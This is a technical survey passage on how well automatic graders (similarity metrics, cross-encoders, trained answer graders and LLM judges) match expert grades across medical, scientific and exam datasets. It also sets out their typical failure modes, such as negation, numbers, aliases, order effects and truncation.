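A specialist question often has several acceptable answers, but the reference usually contains only one. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) describe a student whose program converted angles to radians but never stored the results. The expert's reference answer tells the student to assign each result to a variable. A tutor could also suggest printing the angles to see that they haven't changed, which would be useful advice but shares few words with the reference.

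Many answers also deserve partial credit, which a binary label can't express. For a six-point exam question in Gobrecht and colleagues' data, students had to describe effectiveness and efficiency. The reference answer defines efficiency as the ratio of output to input in monetary terms. One student explained that water is an effective way to put out a fire, and that expensive wine would also work but wouldn't be efficient. The official grade was four points.

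Finally, some errors are more serious than others. In a long medical answer, one false sentence about whether a disease is hereditary can matter more than several missing details, but it hardly changes a similarity score because the rest of the answer still matches the reference. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for training answer graders, also gives equal weight to a dangerous answer and a slightly imprecise one if both are labelled "incorrect".

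### Medicine

Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, collected 25 common questions from patients with complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases. Seven LLMs answered each question, giving 175 answers. Three physicians who specialize in these diseases rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The physicians agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.852. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters.

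Expert-written references would have taken too long, so Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the references. The physicians had rated those answers 4.77 on average. Automatic graders then scored the other 150 answers. The table shows each grader's Spearman correlation with the physicians' average rating.

| Grader | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.240 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 | – |
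| BLEU | 0.361 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.406 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.506 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.552 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.596 | 0.409 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4 | 0.758 | 0.690 |

(For the two GPT models without a reference, the paper's text gives 0.66 instead.)

The similarity metrics did worst. The physicians' average ratings of the six remaining LLMs ranged from 2.64 to 3.53, but the LLMs' average BERTScores ranged only from 0.84 to 0.88. Mistral-7B received the second-lowest METEOR score, although the physicians ranked it second-highest.

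GPT-4 had an advantage as a judge because the references were its own answers. But its correlation was still 0.69 without them, so this doesn't explain most of its lead. The references raised the correlation most for the weakest judge, DeepSeek-R1, from 0.183 to 0.506. A small cross-encoder probably contains even less information about rare diseases, so its grades would depend heavily on a good reference.

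GPT-4 did less well at separating good answers from bad ones. When Zhao and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high accuracy" and 1 to 3 as "low", the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the physicians' fell to about 0.5. If GPT-4 and the physicians each put half of the answers in each class, a correlation of 0.5 would mean they agreed on only 75% of them. Part of the drop comes from answers near the cut-off, where a single physician's rating can decide the class.

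GPT-4 made some serious mistakes. It gave high scores to well-organized answers that contained clinically important errors, for example about how a disease develops or whether it is hereditary. It also penalized cautious or clumsy wording more than the physicians did. GPT-4o was usually consistent, but its scores varied for an answer about the hereditary risk of one of the diseases. The physicians had given this answer a 5. GPT-4o graded it 50 times and gave it a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%.

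In cardiology, the available check is much smaller. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to grade answers to 417 questions about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. DeepSeek-R1 was also given the passage each question came from. One experienced specialist then checked 20 of the grades, all for answers from the same model.

| | Expert: correct | Expert: partly correct | Expert: incorrect |
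|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge rejected 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The expert confirmed every answer that the judge had accepted, but found that three of the seven rejected answers were correct. Because the expert checked so few answers, the true share of correct answers among those the judge rejects could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%, and up to a quarter of the answers it accepts could be wrong. The LLM judge that Feng and colleagues tested also made most of its errors by rejecting correct answers.

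Ahrens and colleagues also show how similarity metrics can mislead. They compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one trained on questions and answers from the specialist literature and one that looked up passages before answering. Of seven models, BERTScore ranked the trained version first, with 0.39, and the look-up version last, with 0.02. When a cardiologist graded the models on 50 other questions, using four categories from "incorrect" to "correct", the look-up version tied for first place, ahead of the trained one.

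The questions were different and mostly harder, so this isn't a direct test of BERTScore. But the likely explanation is that training taught the model to write in the style of the references, which raises its similarity score even if its answers are no more accurate.

Medical researchers still use BERTScore. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of eye-care questions, used raw BERTScore to measure how similar LLMs' answers were to 400 reference answers that an ophthalmologist had prepared and approved.

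### Science

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, had eight materials scientists grade 20 recipes for making new materials, ten from each of two OpenAI models. The reference for each recipe was the procedure from the published research. The graders scored every recipe from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, taking an average of 23 minutes per recipe. Five of the eight were master's students, so "expert" means something different here than in the rare-disease study.

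The next table shows how consistent the graders were and how well the November 2024 version of GPT-4o matched their average scores. The group of three graders came from one institution and was the most confident in its grades.

| Criterion | ICC, all eight | ICC, group of three | GPT-4o's correlation with all eight | GPT-4o's correlation with the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
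| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Procedure similar to the reference | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Feasible in a laboratory | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Suitable tests of the product | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Predicted properties similar to the reference | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

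The negative ICC for feasibility means that the eight graders' scores for the same recipe differed more than the recipes' average scores differed from each other. An average of such scores is almost meaningless, so an automatic grader could match it only by luck. The three confident graders did agree on feasibility, with an ICC of 0.70, but GPT-4o's correlation with them was still −0.04, so noisy human grades can't fully explain its failure on this criterion. This weakness doesn't show in the overall correlation of 0.75, even though whether a procedure would work in a laboratory is one of the most important things to know about it.

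With only 20 recipes, that overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.90. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a lower correlation with all eight graders (0.61) but a higher one with the group of three (0.80), so the study can't show which version grades better.

BERTScore's correlation with the eight graders was −0.24, BLEU's was −0.23 and ROUGE-L's was −0.12. The sample is so small that these results are compatible with zero, so they suggest that similarity metrics are useless for this task, not that better recipes are less similar to the reference.

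*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, tested LLM judges on 48 answers to specialized biology questions. A small LLM wrote the answers, and three biologists with doctorates scored them. Each question had its own list of 1 to 22 points that an answer should cover. The judges also used these lists, so they followed a marking scheme instead of comparing each answer with a single reference.

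The table shows how far each judge's score was from the biologists' average, as a percentage of the scale. In the first column, the judge scored the whole list at once. In the second, it gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each point, and a program added them up.

| Grader | Whole list at once | One point at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 |
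| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Three non-experts | 18.7 | – |

The non-experts were research assistants who had taken at most an introductory college course in biology. GPT-4.1's grades were closer to the biologists' than the research assistants' were, but when Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, its lead shrank to 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The main results don't include a measure of how much the biologists agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether an error of 12% is close to the best any grader could achieve.

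More elaborate prompts usually didn't help. When software rewrote GPT-4o's instructions to improve its scores on artificial examples, its error on the biology answers rose from 13.1% to 28.3%.

Splitting the list into single points helped the three weaker judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku most of all. This could also help cross-encoders, since each point could serve as a short reference and a program could add up the verdicts to give partial credit. But Dev and colleagues didn't test a cross-encoder, and simply adding up the verdicts would count a dangerous error the same as a minor omission unless an expert weighted the points differently.

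### University exams

The grader that Gobrecht and colleagues tested in 2024 works much like a cross-encoder. It reads the question, the reference answer, the maximum number of points and the student's answer together, and returns a number of points. The researchers built it on a large open-source transformer, which they don't name, and trained it on graded exams from IU International University of Applied Sciences, where they work.

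To compare the model with people, the researchers took 100 old exam answers from each of 16 courses and treated the official grades as correct. Four tutors regraded the 1,600 answers without seeing those grades. Each tutor took four courses that they were qualified to grade but hadn't graded before. The table shows how far the model's and the tutors' grades were from the official grades, as a percentage of the available points.

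| | Model | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,600 answers, median deviation | 11% | 20% |
| All 1,600 answers, mean deviation | 18% | 29% |
| All 1,600 answers, correlation | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Without six courses, median deviation | 10% | 17% |
| Without six courses, mean deviation | 18% | 22% |
| Without six courses, correlation | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The model's grades were closer to the official grades than the tutors' were in 15 of the 16 courses. In six courses the tutors' grades were very far from the official ones, so Gobrecht and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other 1,000 answers. The model was still closer, but its correlation with the official grades was almost the same as the tutors'. The remaining difference therefore probably came from how strictly the tutors graded and how much of the scale they used. The model had an advantage here because it had learned the university's grading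 habits from thousands of official grades.

It is also easier than it sounds for a model to come closer to the official grade than a second person does. Suppose that every person's mark is the true mark plus an independent random error of typical (root-mean-square) size $s$. Two people's marks then typically differ by $\sqrt{2}\,s$, because both make errors. A grader that always gave the true mark would differ from the official grade by $s$, or 71% as much. The model's root-mean-square deviation from the official grade was 69% of the tutors' on all 1,600 answers. This is slightly below the 71% expected of a perfect grader, which suggests that the tutors made larger errors than the original graders. Without the six courses the figure was 87%, which puts the model between a typical tutor and a perfect grader.

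The model did worse on longer questions. In a separate test on questions that weren't in its training data, its average error was 15% of the available points on six-point questions and 25% on those worth 18 points. Gobrecht and colleagues note that 18-point questions were rare in the training data, which may be part of the reason.

For *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) gave seven LLMs ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The lecturers, most of whom had written the questions, graded 1,120 answers in points, as they would grade a student's. They didn't know which model had written each answer.

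GPT-4V, then one of the strongest LLMs, graded the same answers. In the best setup, its grades had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers' grades for whole exams, but only about 0.7 for single questions. An exam has about 15 questions, so errors on single questions partly cancel in the total. The models were also easy to tell apart, with average results between 22% and 59%. The correlation of 0.948 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4V could rank these seven models, but little evidence that its mark on any particular answer was right.

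Reference answers improved the judges' grading on questions without images. Without graded examples, adding a reference raised GPT-4V's correlation from 0.607 to 0.696 and Llama 3's from 0.452 to 0.603. With neither references nor graded examples, Mixtral, a weaker judge, gave full marks to 68% of the answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4V. Without references, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, which the lecturers had placed narrowly first.

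Good answers were harder to grade than bad ones. GPT-4V's correlation with the lecturers was 0.81 on answers from Llava, the weakest model, but 0.48 on answers from Claude, the strongest. Dinh and colleagues suspect this is because Claude did better in the exams than GPT-4V. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, but so have the models that write the answers. A judge's results on weak answers are therefore still a poor predictor of how well it will grade strong ones.

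Van Mullem and colleagues reported better results more recently. They built an LLM judge to score replies to students' programming questions from 0 to 5, based on how well the replies covered the teaching points in an expert's reference answer. On 100 LLM replies, the judge gave exactly the same score as a subject expert in 55% of cases and was within one point in 92%. Its weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.655. However, the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the judge's prompt to fit the expert's scores on the same 100 replies, so it would probably agree with the expert less often on new ones.

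Similarity scores can be more useful if an expert first grades a few answers to each question. In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues used four bi-encoders to measure how similar 2,273 student answers from an introductory computer science course were to the reference answers. Two instructors had scored each student answer from 0 to 5. Across all 80 questions, the correlation between similarity and grade was only 0.48 to 0.54.

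Grades also depended more on similarity to the reference answer for some questions than for others. On some questions, almost every student got full marks, however similar their answer was to the reference. Desmarais and colleagues therefore gave each question its own conversion from similarity to grade. To grade a new answer, their method averages the known grades of 15 other answers to the same question, giving more weight to those with similarity scores close to the new answer's. Its typical error was about 0.72 points out of 5, slightly lower than that of earlier transformers trained for grading.

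The same method would work with a cross-encoder's scores, and it would allow different thresholds for questions that need them. But collecting 15 expert grades per question is a lot of work for a benchmark with hundreds of questions, and is only worthwhile if many LLMs will answer each one.

### How much of the error comes from the experts

The human ceiling is hard to compare across these studies. The ICCs in the medical and materials studies look fairly similar, at 0.852 and 0.68, but they measure different things. The physicians' figure describes the reliability of one physician's ratings, while the materials scientists' figure describes the average of all eight graders. Averaging removes some individual error, so it makes the reliability look higher. If the average of $k$ graders has an ICC of $r_k$, the ICC of a single grader is

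$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

For the eight materials scientists, this gives $0.68 / (8 - 7 \times 0.68) = 0.21$. Gobrecht and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.586 between the two instructors' grades on the student answers that Desmarais and colleagues used. The next table compares individual experts where the studies allow it.

| Answers | Experts compared | Agreement between individuals |
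|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | Three physicians | 0.85 (ICC) |
| Materials, overall score | Eight researchers | 0.21 (ICC) |
| Materials, overall score | The three most confident | 0.50 (ICC) |
| University exams, 16 courses | Official grader and a tutor | 0.49 (correlation) |
| Introductory computer science | Two instructors | 0.59 (correlation) |

The physicians agreed with one another far more closely than any other group did. All three were senior specialists in the same small field, and Zhao and colleagues asked them to grade only accuracy. The materials scientists specialized in different areas, from thin films to computer modeling, and had to grade seven qualities. Some had little confidence in their own grades.

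These figures also show how high a correlation an automatic grader could reach. If the experts' errors are random, a grader that always gave the true score would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{r_k}$ with their average. For the materials scientists that is $\sqrt{0.68} = 0.82$, so GPT-4o's overall correlation of 0.75 is close to the limit. In the rare-disease study, the average of the three physicians has an ICC of about 0.95, which gives a limit of about 0.97. GPT-4's correlation of 0.758 is well below this and BERTScore's 0.406 is much further below, so most of the disagreement came from the automatic graders' errors.

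This calculation is not possible for the electrocardiography, SciEx and programming results, because only one expert graded each answer. GPT-4V's correlation of 0.7 on the SciEx questions would be nearly as good as a second lecturer's if two lecturers' grades correlated at 0.75, but clearly worse if they correlated at 0.95.

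## Where do learned graders go wrong?

Learned graders can accept wrong answers, reject right ones, or change their scores for reasons unrelated to correctness. An evaluator can check for most of these faults by taking answers with known labels, changing one detail, and seeing whether the verdict changes when it should. Answers can also be tailored to score well without being right. Researchers have tested similarity models and bi-encoders for these faults more often than trained answer graders such as BEM and BERT-as-a-Judge.

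### Related words with different meanings

The RoBERTa cross-encoder that Li and colleagues tested tended to accept related words with different meanings, such as "left" for "right", "pear" for "apple" and "item B" for "item A". BERTScore tended to do the same. The researchers had two annotators analyze 63 random errors from each of seven graders.

The likely cause is that BERT and its relatives learn what a word means from the words around it. "Left" and "right" occur in nearly the same sentences, so the model gives them similar vectors. Li and colleagues found the problem most obvious in short answers, which contain little else to compare. Their sample consists only of errors, so it shows what kind of mistake these graders make but not how often.

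An evaluator can test for this by replacing the key word in each correct answer with another word from the same category and counting how many of the altered answers the grader accepts. The remedy is to train the grader on many pairs of correct and altered answers. BERT-as-a-Judge was trained on a large number of multiple-choice answers and agrees with its labels on 97.7% of them, so a cross-encoder can learn to tell "A" from "B", but learning to distinguish option letters probably doesn't help it much in telling one fruit from another.

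### Negation

"The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" differ by one word. Text encoders tend to give such pairs a high cosine similarity, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points out. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this to the usual definition of similarity, which mainly reflects topic and so treats a sentence and its negation as similar.

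*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test, because it includes the cross-encoder that SAS uses for English. NevIR is a benchmark for search models. Each item has two passages that differ only in a negation, such as a box being "locked" or "unlocked", and one question for each passage. A model gets the item right only if it ranks the correct passage higher for both questions. Guessing would score 25%, while a model that ignored the negation completely would score 0% because it would rank the same passage first both times.

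| Model | Type | Items right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Word overlap | 2.0% |
| stsb-roberta-large (English SAS) | Cross-encoder, similarity | 24.9% |
| nli-deberta-v3-base | Cross-encoder, entailment | 30.2% |
| MonoT5-base | Cross-encoder, search | 34.9% |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder, search | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | LLM | 77.3% |

People scored 100%, while the SAS model did no better than guessing. This result somewhat overstates the model's weakness as a grader, because it was trained to compare two sentences and the test required matching questions with passages. Size doesn't explain why the best cross-encoder did better, since it has fewer parameters than the SAS model. Joint processing doesn't explain it either, since both models process the two texts together. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the best cross-encoder's training data contained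 more or better examples of negation.

Training on NevIR's 948 training pairs greatly improved MonoT5-base's handling of negation, raising its NevIR score from 34.9% to 71.3%. It also improved on a second benchmark, whose questions exclude something ("What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"), while the other kinds of model trained on NevIR did not. But the training damaged MonoT5-base's ordinary search ability. It scored only 0.16 on a standard search test, where 1 means that the right passage always comes first. When the researchers chose the stopping point based on both tasks, it scored 0.30 on search and 71.6% on NevIR. Anyone who trains a grader on negation should also check that it still grades ordinary answers as well as before.

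Negation tests written by an LLM may be too easy. For *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 1,500 items covering many types of negation. Nearly all the cross-encoders, including the SAS model, did well on these items, but models did worse on NevIR, where people wrote the questions. Some of the generated items must also be faulty or unclear, because human annotators got only about 66% of them right. On NevIR, models handled words like "not" better than prefixes like "un-" or verbs like "refuse". A grader's test set should therefore contain all three kinds of negation, not just correct answers with "not" added.

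*NSFL* (2026) offers a remedy for embedding models that needs no further training. Let $S(q_1, d)$ be the similarity between a passage $d$ and a question without the negation, and $S(q_2, d)$ the similarity with the negated question. The method replaces the second score with

$$S'(q_2, d) = 2\,S(q_2, d) - S(q_1, d)$$

The correction doubles the change in score that the negation causes. Suppose the wrong passage scores 0.80 without the negation and 0.78 with it, while the right passage scores 0.74 without it and 0.76 with it. The wrong passage still ranks first on the negated question. Doubling the changes lowers the wrong passage to 0.76 and raises the right one to 0.78, so the right one ranks first. The correction raised the share of NevIR items that models got right by 19 to 25 percentage points. To use it in grading, an evaluator would need a version of each text without the negation,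 and nobody has shown that it works for cross-encoders.

### Numbers and dates

A grader should reject "1946" if the reference is "1945", but the two answers have the same form and occur in similar sentences. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on such differences. For a question like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each model had to give "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" a higher similarity than "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". Across 1,000 questions in 18 number formats, the models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Models based on BERT and similar encoders scored 51%.

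Accuracy was lower for longer numbers, falling from an average of 55.9% for one-digit integers to 50.0% for four-digit ones, which include years. One cause is that the software often splits a long number into pieces before the model processes it. For example, "1,100" becomes "1", a comma and "100", which obscures its size. Writing numbers as words helped only slightly.

The surrounding sentence also makes numbers harder to tell apart. Deng and colleagues put every integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared neighbouring values. Almost all the similarities were close to 1, while bare numbers were easier to distinguish.

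All 13 models process each text separately, whereas a cross-encoder can compare the digits directly, so it may do better. Deciding whether 20% is "over 15%" is also harder than checking whether two numbers are the same. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that SAS often disagreed with people about amounts, dates and years. But when they removed the NQ-open questions with a number in the reference, SAS's Kendall correlation with the human labels fell, from 0.11 to 0.10 on pairs without shared words and from 0.41 to 0.35 on the others. If numbers were its main weakness, the correlation should have risen. Many numerical answers in that dataset are wrong, and SAS may have correctly given most of them low scores.

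Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also tried to fix the problem through training. They used pairs in which a number and its written form counted as a match, and a number and the next one up or down counted as a mismatch. This made no significant difference to the cross-encoder, and the bi-encoder performed the same or worse.

A simple test is to change each correct number by one, or each date by a year, and count how many of the new answers the grader accepts. Checking numbers with code is probably a better remedy than more training, because code can compare them exactly. However, the code has to convert units. In one *SQuAD* example that Bulian and colleagues discuss, the reference is "50–140 cm" and the candidate is "0.5–1.4 m". A rule that required the same digits would reject this correct answer.

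### False details added to a right answer

BEM generally accepts answers that are more specific than the reference, even when the extra detail could be false. This is because the passage supported whatever BEM's training answers added, so BEM had little opportunity to learn that an added detail can be false. For example, one question asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, and the reference was "HIV/AIDS". The raters approved of "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which is a better answer because the added fact is true.

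Kamalloo and colleagues showed in a 2023 study that BEM accepts some wrong LLM answers that contain invented claims. An evaluator can measure this fault directly by adding a false middle name, place or exact date to correct answers and checking whether the grader still accepts them. The test should also include correct answers with true additions, since a grader that rejected every addition would pass a test with only false ones.

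More training on answer pairs can't fully teach a grader to judge details that the reference answer lacks, because the question and the two answers often don't show whether such a detail is true. An entailment model could at least find the answers that need checking, because an answer with an added detail entails the reference, but the reference doesn't entail the answer. The evaluator could then send those answers to a person or to an LLM judge that can look up facts. None of the studies described here has measured how well this works.

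### Names, translations and technical terms

The correct answers that SAS rejects often involve names. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus examined the NQ-open answers that people had marked definitely correct but SAS had scored very low. Names of people and places, including aliases, formed the largest group. The table shows examples of their categories.

| Category | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
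| Acronym | OWN | Oprah Winfrey Network |
| Alias | Randall Flagg | Walter Padick |
| Description | the father of the radio | Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi |
| Medical term | shoulder blade | scapula |

Some of the low scores were not errors by SAS. One question was about the B-25 bomber that flew into the Empire State Building. The reference answer was the aircraft's nickname, "Old John Feather Merchant", and the candidate answer was "1945". The question was too vague to have a single reference answer, and the two answers are dissimilar, so a low score was reasonable.

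An acronym at least shares letters with its full form, but nothing in the names "Randall Flagg" and "Walter Padick" shows that they are the same character in Stephen King's *Dark Tower* novels, so a model has to have learned this beforehand. Translations and technical synonyms are difficult for the same reason. The German SAS model missed matches between German terms and Latin-derived technical terms, probably because it was trained for only one language.

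Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tried to reduce these errors by training the bi-encoder on about 40,000 pairs of American public figures' names. Some pairs were two forms of one person's name, such as "Rulan Chao Pian" and its Chinese form, and the others were random pairings. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human labels before and after this training. It includes BERTScore because BERTScore can use the bi-encoder's token vectors.

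| Pairs | Bi-encoder, before | Bi-encoder, after | BERTScore, before | BERTScore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open, no shared words | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| NQ-open, some shared words | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| SQuAD, no shared words | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SQuAD, some shared words | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The gains are small, and the researchers didn't give SAS the same training, so its effect on SAS is unknown. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to tell different people apart. For a question about the killer in the series *Sharp Objects*, the reference was "Amma" and the candidate was "Luke". The bi-encoder's score for this wrong answer fell from 0.21 to −0.03. Recognizing aliases is harder to learn from examples because each alias is a separate fact, so learning those of American public figures doesn't help a model recognize Randall Flagg's.

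A list of aliases is a more direct remedy. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus suggest using Wikipedia or a similar database for place names, and an evaluator could add the aliases to the references before grading. The same list can be used to test a grader, if the evaluator also includes different people with similar names so that the grader can't pass by accepting everything. Larger models know more aliases, but LLM judges sometimes use their knowledge to override the reference.

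### Scores that depend on the order of the answers

SAS gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the pair fails or passes depending on which answer comes first.

A cross-encoder's score can change when the two answers are swapped. Each token's position is part of its input vector, so swapping the answers changes the attention weights in the first layer, and this change carries through the later layers to the final score. A model can still learn to give both orders the same score, but the usual training loss doesn't require it. If each training pair appears in only one order, the loss never compares the two scores. A bi-encoder doesn't have this problem, because it processes each answer separately and cosine similarity doesn't depend on order.

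One can test a similarity model for this error by scoring every pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus give only one example, "11" and "eleven", so it isn't clear how common such reversals are. Averaging the two scores would make the result independent of order, but the average for this pair is 0.49, so the grader would consistently reject a correct answer. The gap of 0.80 between the two scores is more useful as a warning that a person should look at the pair.

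Averaging the scores from both orders of the reference and candidate is a bad idea for a trained answer grader like BEM. The two answers have different roles, and BEM became less accurate when its developers made it symmetric. A better test is to take interchangeable answers, such as "11" and "eleven", and check that the grader accepts them in both orders.

### Scores that are all nearly the same

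A score is useless for grading if right and wrong answers receive almost the same number. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, by Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, gives an extreme example from February 2026. The researchers collected questions from the forum r/AskReddit and had an LLM summarize people's replies to each one as a reference. Four LLMs then answered 11,515 of the questions. The researchers computed each answer's cosine similarity with the reference, using averaged vectors from RoBERTa-large. They also ran an entailment model, which takes both texts together and classifies the answer as following from the reference, contradicting it or doing neither.

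| LLM | Cosine similarity | Answer follows from the reference | Answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.51% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.20% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.10% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

The examples in Krishnappa and colleagues' paper cast doubt on their conclusion that the LLMs preserve the meaning of the references while using different words. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, the reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which is Gemma's answer. The similarity is still 99.52%. Another answer is just a list of words such as "hello", "thanks" and "deadline", while its reference describes people's replies in full sentences. Their similarity is 97.95%.

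A more likely explanation is that all the vectors have a large part in common, whatever the text says. Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a shared vector $m$ and an individual part that is $r$ times as long as $m$. If the individual parts of two texts are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other, meaning that the texts have nothing in common beyond $m$, the cosine is

$$\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + r^2|m|^2} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

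With $r = 0.1$, two unrelated texts would score 99%. RoBERTa-large was not trained to produce sentence vectors, so nothing in its training would have removed the shared part.

The study doesn't test graders directly. Most of its questions ask for opinions or experiences and have no correct answer, and its similarity score is computed from separate vectors, not by a cross-encoder. But it does show how an evaluator could wrongly take a high score as a sign of a good answer. The simplest check is to score each answer against the reference for a different question. If those mismatched pairs average 98%, a score of 99% means very little. Subtracting this baseline, as BERTScore's rescaling does, makes the scores easier to read but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

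Scores can also be well spread out but fall on the wrong side of the threshold. This apparently happened with BLEURT, which rejected nearly every LLM answer. BERT-as-a-Judge doesn't seem to have either problem. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues varied its threshold over a wide range and its accuracy stayed almost the same, which means few of its scores lie in the middle.

### Long answers

When an input exceeds a model's limit, the software cuts some of the text, and the grader still returns a normal-looking score. Which part is lost depends on the order of the input and the software's settings. BEM's input starts with the candidate, followed by the reference and the question. If these have 600, 5 and 15 tokens, four markers bring the total to 624, which is above BERT's limit of 512. If the software cuts the end of the joined input, the reference and the question disappear, and BEM grades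 an answer with nothing to compare it with. If the software shortens only the candidate, the last 112 tokens of the answer disappear, usually including the final answer.

An evaluator can test whether the grader is cutting off long answers by adding harmless sentences to the beginning of a correct answer and seeing whether the score drops suddenly at a certain length. If it does, the software should keep the end of the answer instead of the beginning, or the evaluator should use an encoder with a longer input limit.

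Even when the whole answer fits in the grader's input, the grader may treat the wrong part as the final answer. Nemotron, the LLM that labelled the training data for BERT-as-a-Judge, occasionally made this mistake, and a cross-encoder trained on its labels could learn to make it too. A good test is a solution that reaches the correct number halfway through and then ends with a different one.

Asking the LLMs for shorter answers avoids both problems but makes the answers less accurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared replies that could include reasoning with replies limited to the final answer. When only the final answer was allowed, the average share of correct answers across 36 LLMs fell from 73.6% to 43.1% on GSM8K's school mathematics and from 60.2% to 48.4% on DROP. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it fell only from 62.0% to 59.4%. For mathematics, letting the LLM reason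 and removing the reasoning before grading is therefore better.

### New subjects, languages and answer styles

A grader can do well on its own test set and worse elsewhere. The best-measured example is a change in answer style. The version of BERT-as-a-Judge trained on formatted answers misgraded 6.0% of free-form multiple-choice answers, compared with 2.4% for the version trained on free-form answers. It also did worse on free-form answers to questions about a passage, but in mathematics the difference was small (6.9% compared with 6.5%).

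A new language mattered less, at least for multiple choice, and BERT-as-a-Judge also graded well on unfamiliar benchmarks of the same types. Experts would have to grade a sample of answers to show whether it also does so in an unfamiliar specialist field.

Results on new LLMs can be misleading when the test is small. The grader's accuracy on mathematics answers from the smallest Ministral-3 model rose from 81.4% to 86.5% when that model's answers were left out of the training data. These figures are averages over five benchmarks, including two AIME exams with only 30 questions each, so changing about eight verdicts on those exams would be enough to explain the rise.

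The share of correct answers can also shift. Among the human ratings that BEM learned from, 69.9% of the candidates were acceptable, but in its test set only 45.3% were. A grader trained on mostly correct answers learns to lean towards "correct". If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same in both sets, the evaluator can correct the score $p$ by adjusting its odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.453/0.547}{0.699/0.301} \approx 0.36 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

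After the correction, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.35, and an answer needs an original score of about 0.74 to have an even chance of being right. Bulian and colleagues tuned BEM's threshold on the training set, where this shift doesn't appear. BEM still reached 89.8% on the test set, so most of its scores were probably far from the threshold. The correction matters more when a grader gives many scores near the threshold, or when a weak LLM gets most of the questions wrong.

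## Can a benchmark score be trusted when its grader makes mistakes?

A grader's mistakes can raise or lower a model's benchmark score. Even if the grader is equally error-prone for all models, its mistakes make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. An evaluator can correct for these mistakes by having experts grade some of the answers, but to compare models, the experts usually need to grade answers from each one.

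### How grading errors change a score

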